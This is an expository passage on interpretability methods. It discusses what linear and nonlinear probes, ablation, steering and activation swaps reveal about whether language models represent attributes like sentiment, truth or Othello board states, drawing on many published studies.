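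Critics require more than a pattern. Chandler reports Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs explain behaviour only when they are internal states that help to cause it. Cummins goes further, arguing that even if the chess program contained the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", it would only execute that instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. For Cummins, knowledge or belief requires at least a representation in the system that serves as a premise in its reasoning and is open to revision in light of evidence. Unlike Yetman's conditions, these are necessary, and an implied classifier gives us no state that meets them.

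Behaviour can support some claims without our settling this dispute. If a model treats favourable reviews as favourable across many tasks and wordings, we can reasonably say that it distinguishes them, and an interpretationist may call that belief or representation. This behaviour doesn't establish whether any single internal feature is responsible, or whether changing one would alter all of those behaviours together. Interpretationism was not meant to answer such questions. Dennett thinks that rich, reliable behaviour severely constrains how a system works inside, but his main target was the idea that each belief must be a separate internal state.

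### Bayesian behaviour without stored probabilities

A system can behave as Bayes' rule requires without representing any probabilities. Sanborn and Chater argued in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016) that the brain may do this by drawing samples of possible explanations.

A crude sampler for the toy reviews shows how this can work. After reading "good film good", it tosses a coin to choose the positive or the negative word list and draws three words from that list. It repeats this until the three words match the review, then keeps the label of the list it used. The positive list produces a match 5.4% of the time and the negative list 0.6% of the time, so nine out of ten kept labels are "positive". If the sampler then draws the next word from the same list, that word is "good" with probability 0.28, as the mixture formula gives. The sampler never calculates 0.9 or 0.28, which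 appear only as frequencies over many runs.

A sampler that draws few samples will misjudge probabilities. Sanborn and Chater use this to explain well-known human errors, such as judging that two events together are more likely than one of them.

This is a strong reason not to infer a stored posterior from Bayesian behaviour, but it has two limits. First, a language model's network outputs the probability of every token before any program draws a word, so the last layer of an accurate model still has to vary with the posterior wherever the next word depends on it. Second, the sampler still represents the attribute. At any moment it holds a label, which carries information about the review, determines the next word, and is sometimes wrong. The sampler therefore has an internal state that stands for "positive", even though it stores no probability that the review is positive.

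### Tracking an attribute and having the concept

Dennett points out that a thermostat has no concept of heat, though it tracks temperature and one could say that it believes the room is too cold. If the same mechanism is connected to other devices, it will control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that something is too high or too low.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It can see people shivering, hear complaints about the cold, and conclude from being in Winnipeg in December that the weather is probably freezing. It checks the draught-proofing and buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives the system more ways to infer its states from other states and to draw new conclusions from them. Eventually we can't imagine the system doing any job except heating a room, and it becomes natural to say that it has beliefs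 about heat.

A sentiment feature could be as limited as the original thermostat. Suppose its value rises with words such as "good" and "lovely" and falls with words such as "bad" and "dreadful". It would track sunshine in weather reports as well as it tracks opinions in film reviews. Someone with the concept of a favourable review can draw conclusions that such a feature doesn't support. They know that a critic who liked a film would probably recommend it, that a paid critic might praise a film they hated, and that a review can admire the costumes and still be hostile.

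Many accounts tie concepts to this kind of inference. Harding mentions one of them, conceptual role semantics, on which a representation's content depends on its role within the system. Yetman's four conditions are deliberately weaker and leave open whether a representation amounts to a concept. A network could meet them with a state that affects its next word but that the network can't report or use in reasoning. This case fits a distinction in Steiner's *Mental Explicitness*, on which a representation can be in a system without being a representation for the system.

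## What does a successful probe add?

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from the model's activations. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations vary with the attribute. A probe can therefore identify a state inside the model to examine, which the implied classifier cannot do because Bayes' rule uses only output probabilities. However, the probe may be recognising the attribute itself, rather than showing that the model does.

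### Running a probe

An experiment on sentiment usually goes like this:

1. Collect reviews that people have labelled positive or negative, and set some aside for testing. Keep all reviews of one film in the same group, so that the probe can't score well on the test just by recognising the film.
2. Run the language model on each review without supplying the label, and record its activations h at one layer. Researchers often use the last token, because its activations can draw on the whole review. The model's parameters stay fixed.
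3. Train the probe on the recorded activations. The most common kind is linear. It computes w · h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.
4. Repeat this for every layer, choose the best layer using a separate set of reviews, and measure the probe's accuracy on the test reviews.

This takes one run per review, and nobody tells the model the sentiment. A linear probe that works gives us a direction in the activations, w, along which favourable and hostile reviews differ. That satisfies Harding's criterion of information, though not the criterion of use, which needs an intervention. (The regressions that recovered belief states from transformers were probes too, with a posterior as the target instead of a human label.)

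Two equally accurate probes can give different directions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. They pointed out that logistic regression, the standard training method, tilts the probe's direction w to offset any other feature that overlaps with the one of interest. They proposed finding the direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, which generalised about as well as logistic regression in the larger models they tried.

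### What an unrestricted probe can do

Suppose we put no limit on the probe's complexity. Write A for the attribute, X for the text and h(X) for the activations. Since the network computes the activations from the text, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(A; h(X)) ≤ I(A; X)

Here I is mutual information, as in Harding's criterion. Processing can lose information about sentiment but can't add any. If no two texts produce the same activations, no information is lost and the two sides are equal.

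In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, gives different activations for different sentences. They concluded that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption for transformers that read from left to right. With probability 1, different texts give different last-token activations, both in a randomly initialised model and after any finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts that gave the same activations, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from one layer's activations.

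A powerful enough probe could therefore recover the review from the activations and then judge the sentiment of the words. It could do this with an untrained network, or even with a system that replaces each sentence with a unique whole number, an example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). Much as with the implied classifier, such a probe exists whether or not the network tracks sentiment, so its existence isn't evidence that the network does.

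### Simple probes or powerful ones?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, because a weak probe only underestimates that information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer.

They applied this to part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT's activations, which depend on the whole sentence, with two word-level controls that ignore context. One was fastText, which supplies a pretrained vector for each word, and the other ("one-hot") gave each word an arbitrary code. Three of the languages show the range of results, in bits:

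| Language | Uncertainty at the start | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It won in all eleven at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, but its largest advantage, in English, was about 12% of the initial uncertainty. Most of the information a probe needs for these tasks is available from the words alone.

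The Turkish result can't be a true measure of information, because BERT's activations determine the word and so contain at least as much information as the word's vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to limited training data, which kept the probes from extracting all the information. Their experiment thus partly measured how easy the information was to extract, and they urge other researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

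Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues use a definition called V-information. Choose a family of probes V, such as all linear ones, and let H_V(A | h) be the lowest average of −log p(correct label) that any probe in the family can achieve from the activations. The usable information is then

I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h)

where H_V(A) is the same quantity for probes that see no activations. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, a network can increase the usable information by making the attribute easier to read. An encrypted review and its decrypted version carry the same mutual information about sentiment, but a linear probe could use only the decrypted one.

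The right family of probes depends on the claim being tested. Each layer of a transformer takes weighted sums of the activations it receives, so a linear probe is a reasonable test of whether later layers could easily read a feature. But a linear probe can miss a lot of the information in the activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to exam questions from its activations. The linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, compared with 87.98% for an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

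As a check, the same attention probe was trained on random labels and did no better than chance, but neither would a probe that could answer the questions itself, because random labels have no pattern that carries over to new questions. A better reason to trust the result is that a small probe could hardly learn the facts that the exam questions require. Probing for sentiment is riskier, because a small probe can easily learn that "dreadful" is negative.

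### Random labels with a pattern

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a more demanding check. In their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

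A linear probe on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe did almost as well on labels with no linguistic meaning.

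Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Low selectivity could therefore mean that the probe is too powerful or that the activations make individual words easy to identify.

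A control task also has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), success rates vary with the position of a recorded state, so a probe could score well by working out the position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For film reviews, researchers could shuffle the labels among reviews of the same film. A probe that only recognised films would do equally well with real and shuffled labels.

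### Adding to what the words provide

Conditional probing measures what the activations add to a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together, then subtract the first result from the second. Comparing a probe on the activations alone with a probe on the baseline can be misleading. Suppose a layer recorded parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". A probe on that layer alone would do worse than a probe on the baseline word vectors, even though the layer held the information that the word vectors lacked.

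In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, conditional probing showed that the only part-of-speech information that faded in later layers was what the word vectors already provided. The ordinary comparison had suggested that part-of-speech information faded in general.

For sentiment, the ordinary and conditional comparisons gave nearly the same result. ELMo's first contextual layer provided 0.18 bits more than the word vectors by the ordinary comparison and 0.17 bits by the conditional one, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a two-way label. The baseline was the average of the word vectors, which ignores word order, so the 0.17 bits are information that a linear probe could get from the contextual layer but not from that average. The gain might have been smaller with a stronger baseline.

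### Untrained networks

If training produced the feature, a probe should do better on the trained network than on the same network with random weights, but the difference can be small. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors. The probe's selectivity differed more, at 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. That network mostly passed along word identities, which were enough for the task.

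*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT with random weights achieved better-than-trivial accuracy on the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. The paper recommends treating results from such networks as the baseline to beat. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which, under standard analysis, a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people.

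A probe can score about the same on a trained and an untrained network even when training has improved what the network can do. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, though only the trained network could generate good molecules. The paper concludes that its probes were insensitive to what training had accomplished.

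### Misleading cues

Researchers can also choose test texts whose surface wording suggests the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with requests to an AI assistant. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using activations from the last token before the model replied.

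They then wrote 220 deceptive requests with the help of other language models. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the text itself, using word counts, short sequences of words and characters, or sentence embeddings from a separate network. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, which would happen one time in eight by guessing.

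| Test | Probes on four models | Classifiers on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 92.5% to 94.8% | 83.3% to 86.0% |
| Deceptive requests | 58.2% to 62.3% | 35.9% to 38.6% |

The probes beat the best text classifier by at least 6.5 points on ordinary requests and 19.5 points on deceptive ones. For comparison, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a word-content baseline by 10 points. The probes apparently used something in the activations that the text classifiers missed. But they scored more than 30 points lower when the wording was deceptive, so they probably relied partly on surface cues too.

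Choo and colleagues defined the label for changing the world by the explicit verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user means to book one. The Llama probe was right on 97% of deceptive requests aimed at this label, compared with 73% and 67% for the other two. The 97% is weak evidence of an abstract concept because the label's definition depends on wording.

The probes were also more accurate than the models' own answers. When Choo and colleagues explained the labels in a prompt with four examples, the models got all three labels right for only 54% to 69% of ordinary requests. The probes had 1,600 examples, so the comparison favors them. Choo and colleagues also didn't test whether the models use the information when they choose tools.

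### Does the probe follow the implied classifier?

None of these checks compares the probe with the implied classifier. The informative reviews are those where the two disagree.

Two studies have made a similar comparison using the probability of the text itself. Marks and Tegmark used statements for which the more probable text is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the statement false. Across such negated statements about cities, truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like this, so probability alone could not explain the success of the truth probes.

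Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, come closer to the comparison we need. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, damaged copies of them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. This damage usually makes a sentence both ungrammatical and less probable, so the probe could have learned to detect either property.

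The probe matched linguists' judgements of sentences better than the model's log-probability did. Its scores correlated with log-probability at between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and test. Log-probability did better when both sentences in a pair were grammatical and only one was plausible. The English probe also worked in other languages, where it couldn't rely on English words. For Gemma 2 9B in Swedish, it ranked a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for log-probability.

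These results may not carry over to implied classifiers. A text's probability depends on its length, rare words and subject, but much of that cancels in a ratio between two labels, as "film" did in the toy reviews. No published study appears to have carried out the test proposed below.

Let L be a review's log-likelihood ratio between the "positive" and "negative" labels, which equals the implied log-odds when the priors are equal. A researcher would compute L for several thousand reviews, each labelled by several people, and look for reviews where L clearly disagrees with the human label. The sarcastic "What a wonderful way to lose three hours" might be one. The researcher would then run the model on every review, leaving out the label, and record the activations. The probe would be trained only on reviews where L and the human label agree, so the training data would not favor either. Its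 scores on the reviews where they disagree would show whether it tracks L or the human label. Because L tends to grow with length, the reviews should be about the same length.

The next step is to control for word content by training a baseline classifier on word counts from the same reviews. We can then test whether the probe still follows L or the human label among reviews that the baseline scores alike. Pairs such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" are especially useful because their word counts are identical. Repeating the procedure with activations from an untrained network would show how much of the result depends on training.

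If the probe follows the human label, sentiment can be read from the activations even though the implied classifier doesn't reflect it, so the classifier is a poor guide to what the activations contain. Razin and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their reward models, where the activations separated agreement from disagreement but the implied classifier failed to.

If the probe instead follows L, even where L is wrong, then something inside the model matches the implied classifier's errors during an ordinary run. That would be the best evidence a probe could give that the feature and the classifier are connected, though it would still be only a correlation.

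The probe might follow neither L nor the human label, which would suggest that it had learned some other difference between the training reviews, such as their subject. It might also partly follow both. In that case, separate probes for L and the human label, each trained on equal numbers of reviews where the two agree and where they disagree, could show whether the activations contain two directions or one that mixes them.

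A probe result that disappears after controlling for word content gives no evidence that the model represents more than a tally of words, but a tally may be all the task requires. In the toy reviews, the number of "good"s minus the number of "bad"s determines the posterior exactly, so the result would disappear even if the network tracked the posterior perfectly. Distinguishing a word tally from a representation of the posterior requires reviews in which word order or context changes the sentiment.

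## What does changing an internal feature add?

A successful probe shows that a model's activations vary with an attribute, but the model may not use the pattern the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers change the pattern during a run, let the later layers continue from the altered activations, and compare the output with an ordinary run's. Raising a genuine sentiment feature should make praise more likely without changing much else.

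### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose a network trained on the toy reviews stores the log-odds of "positive" along a direction w of length 1. The feature's value is then w · h, where h is the list of activations, and after "good film good" it is log 9, or about 2.2. If the later layers use this value to predict the next word, we can work out what each edit should do:

| Edit | New activations | Feature's value | Next word "good" | Next word "bad" | Next word "film" |
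|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Remove | h − (w · h)w | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Add 2.2 | h + 2.2w | 4.4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Swap | h + (w · k − w · h)w | −2.2 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

In the last row, k is the list of activations for another review, "bad film bad".

Removing the feature (ablation) tests whether the output requires it. If "good" stayed at 0.28, the network would be getting the sentiment from somewhere else. Adding a multiple of w (steering) tests whether the direction can change the output, which it may do even if the model never relies on that direction in an ordinary run. Swapping tests a more specific claim, that the output changes to match the other review's value. It is therefore the best of these tests for causal use, which means that the output depends on the feature in a way that fits what the feature represents.

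We rarely know exactly what a real network should output after an edit, so researchers need controls. Almost any large change to the activations will disturb the output, so they compare the edit with changes of equal size in random directions. They also check that the text is still fluent, because a model that produces nonsense will also produce less praise. They should also measure attributes that ought to stay the same, as the probability of "film" does in the table. An edit that turns film reviews into restaurant reviews has changed more than sentiment.

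Reversing the edit is another useful check. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes losses that someone has settled from losses that exist only on paper, a difference that affects how much risk people take. They found a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones, and added it at several strengths while the model chose a bet of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by about 13 francs at a strength of +150, but it also rose by about 12 francs at −50, and the median change was zero at every strength. Testing only positive strengths could have made the edit look slightly effective. At −50, about a third of the replies did not consist of exactly the two whole numbers requested, but analyzing only well-formed replies gave the same result.

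### Flipping a square in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4, and the model never received a board or the rules. Its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games don't explain this, because a model trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

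A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as empty, black or white. It misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues then edited the model's internal representation of the board. They picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. Editing one layer wasn't enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, since it could still use the unedited activations for earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

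If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 boards that can occur in play, the model averaged 0.12 errors after the edit. Its predictions from before the edit, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 after the edit and 2.59 before it.

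This is strong evidence that the model uses its board representation to predict moves. A random disturbance could spoil the predictions, but it would rarely produce the legal moves for a different board. The unreachable boards make memorisation even less plausible, because no training game could have paired them with their legal moves. The edited model also meets Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, since it represents a white disc as black and predicts moves accordingly.

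Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, which raised the worry that the nonlinear probe was working out the board itself rather than reading it from the model. The follow-up study *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same trained model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a linear probe can read the board if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and that edits along its directions change the moves in the same way. The earlier linear probes did poorly because they were trained to label discs black or white, whereas the players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

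Later studies have repeated the linear edit. *MetaOthello* (2026) adds the probe's direction at every layer, but notes that editing every layer may not be necessary. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses only altered boards whose legal moves differ from those of the original board. This is sensible because an edit that shouldn't change the legal moves is a poor test of whether the model uses the board.

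A board that a probe can read from the activations doesn't always influence the model's moves this much. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) constructed sequences that led a model to predict illegal moves. The probe's board was closer to the truth than the model's prediction, and training the model together with the probe barely reduced the model's errors. The paper concludes that the causal link between the decoded board and the predicted move was weak.

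### Brackets the model can count but may not need to

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) examined this gap in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. After "([{", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". The basic version used 20 types of bracket, and harder versions used up to 40. The basic models had two layers and chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

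The study compares three quantities. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which for "([{}])" goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure. The stack top is the most recent bracket still open, and it determines which closing bracket is correct.

Linear probes on the final layer's activations gave estimates that correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the depth direction caused no loss of accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed between 2 and 32 of the 64 dimensions, choosing those the probe relied on, and compared this with removing the same number of random dimensions. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

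| Dimensions removed | Distance dimensions | Random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

The distance dimensions mattered less than random ones, which were more likely to overlap with something the output needed.

A transformer's attention determines how much information each position takes from each earlier token. In the second layer of the harder versions, more than 98% of the attention at positions where a bracket had to close went to the stack top. Blocking attention to the stack top cut accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4.

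Sharma and colleagues also removed the distance directions from the queries and keys, the numbers that determine where attention goes. Attention to the stack top then fell by 0.78 to 0.89, nearly all of it, which suggests that the model does use distance information. Removing a direction from the final layer's activations, which the probes read, probably comes too late to affect the search because attention has already fetched the bracket by then. They don't report a random control for the query and key test, so we can't tell how much of the drop was specific to the distance directions.

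The accuracy score also covers only closing brackets. Depth matters for other predictions too, and the model may use it there. A string can end only when no bracket is open, and a bracket must close when the string reaches its maximum depth.

A probe recovered the identity of the stack top perfectly from the final activations, but removing the direction it used did far less damage than blocking the attention link. The model needs the identity of the open bracket to predict the right closing one, so some of that information must have survived the removal.

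### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can also combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated these parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a sparse autoencoder feature, and its strength f is zero for most texts. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable property, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

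The study used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The model was instructed to deceive and answered "True" or "False" to factual statements on subjects such as cities and inventors. An existing truth probe still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a tiny change in each one would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each one's contribution, f times d, from the activations:

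| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most sensitive for the output | 5.4% | 6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so none of these flips came from broken output. Removing the features most aligned with the probe took away more than twice as much of the activations as removing those high on both lists, but flipped half as many answers, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the pattern either. A better explanation is that a feature can align well with the probe but rarely be active, and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing.

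Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so despite the paper's title, the probe had found something that the model uses. But the study does show that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of its direction affect the model's answers. Even this contrast was smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers and features high only on the probe's list flipped 8.5%.

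It is also unclear whether the useful part represents truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as a loss of evidence for "True", but removing a feature that only favoured the word "True" would produce the same pattern.

### Steering without a readable answer

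Steering can also work when the answer is hard to read from the model's activations. A function vector is the average difference between a model's activations with and without worked examples of a task. Adding the vector for naming capital cities to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model name the capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 tasks on each of six models.

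Nadaf tested whether the answer was readable with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier layer's activations to get token probabilities. The answer counted as readable if it was among the ten most probable tokens for more than 10% of prompts, and steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. Steering succeeded and the lens failed in ten combinations, while the reverse happened in only three. On capital cities, steering gave Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 88%, but the lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

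Those readings came from runs without the vector. Even with the vector added, the capital was readable at most 7.8% of the time. This is odd, because at the last layer the lens gives the model's prediction for the next token. The scoring may explain some of the gap, since steering counted as a success if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the very next one.

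Nadaf also tried stronger methods of reading out the answer. A nonlinear probe recovered it in five of the ten cases, so the information was present even though the output layer had not revealed it. For the colours of objects, the probe ranked the right answer in its top ten at least 82% of the time, but so did a control probe trained on shuffled labels, because there are only a few common colours. Without that control, the probe would have appeared to succeed on all six models.

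Passing a function vector through the output layer gives mostly irrelevant tokens, even for tasks where the vector steers the model with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf concludes that the vector works as an instruction to carry out a task, and that later layers turn this instruction into an answer. Similarly, a direction that makes a model write favourably might differ from one that represents a review as favourable.

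### When an edit does nothing

The largest set of failed edits comes from *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which examined six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model, starting at the first of those points. Xun then pushed the activations along each probe's direction, and along random directions of the same length at the same layer. The probe's direction did no better or worse than the random ones in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the answers significantly worse in four and better in one.

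Xun points out that this shows only that a good direction for reading a feature may be a poor one for changing it, not that steering is impossible. For example, suppose a layer contains two numbers, s + n and n, where s is the sentiment and n is something unrelated. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. Suppose the next layer uses their sum, s + 2n. The output depends on sentiment, but pushing along the probe's direction adds to the first number and subtracts the same amount from the second, so the sum doesn't change. Removing the probe's direction makes both numbers equal to n + s/2, so the probe reads zero, but the sum is still s + 2n.

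Marks and Tegmark's difference of averages would give a better direction here if n has the same average for favourable and hostile reviews. Only the first number would then differ between the two averages, and changing it does change the sum.

A model may also store an attribute in a nonlinear form that an edit along a single direction doesn't reach, or keep a duplicate elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues found a duplicate route in one of four small models they trained to match verbs to their subjects. Blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced the other three models' accuracy to chance. The model with the duplicate route sent some of the information through the first layer, so its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the link in both layers.

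Before concluding that a model doesn't use an attribute, researchers should therefore check that they have removed it. They can train a new probe on the edited activations, edit several layers at once, and try nonlinear methods. In the example with two numbers, a new probe could still recover some of the sentiment from n + s/2. Tiwari and colleagues cite earlier work recommending that an intervention remove all of the target attribute and leave unrelated information intact.

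### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can give later layers a combination of activations that no text would produce, and their response may then tell us little about an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that three common methods all move activations away from their natural distribution. Even swapping can do this, though every value it uses occurs naturally. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

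They give an example in which this produces a false success. Each input to a small network is a list of four numbers:

- Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and passes on the result only if it is positive. The result is not positive for any of these four inputs, so the unit outputs 0. The average of class A minus the average of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. The network now assigns the input to class A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that no real class A input activates.

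Unnatural activations can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activations from their natural range and testing it in many contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one context may change the output in another. For methods that learn where to make a swap, they also tested a penalty that keeps the edited activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a small synthetic test, the penalty reduced a measure of the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still worked more than 99% of the time. They stress that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

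### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To swap a feature's value, researchers need to know where the feature is in the activations. Distributed alignment search learns this from data. It expresses the activations in new coordinates with a reversible function, swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs, and converts the result back. It then adjusts the function until the network's outputs after a swap match those of a proposed algorithm.

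If the map can be as complex as we like, passing this test means nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a map can match essentially any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations for each possible output. Since the activations identify the input, a complex enough map can in effect look up the algorithm's answer and return activations that produce it. Unrestricted probes have the same problem.

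They also showed that a computer can learn maps like this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. With a complex nonlinear map, swaps in Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm 100% of the time, even though those models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

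Linear maps may miss attributes that a network stores nonlinearly, but unrestricted maps can find attributes that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear feature, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing on new material also helps, since the complex map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a nonlinear form. That is some reason to start with linear maps, though researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

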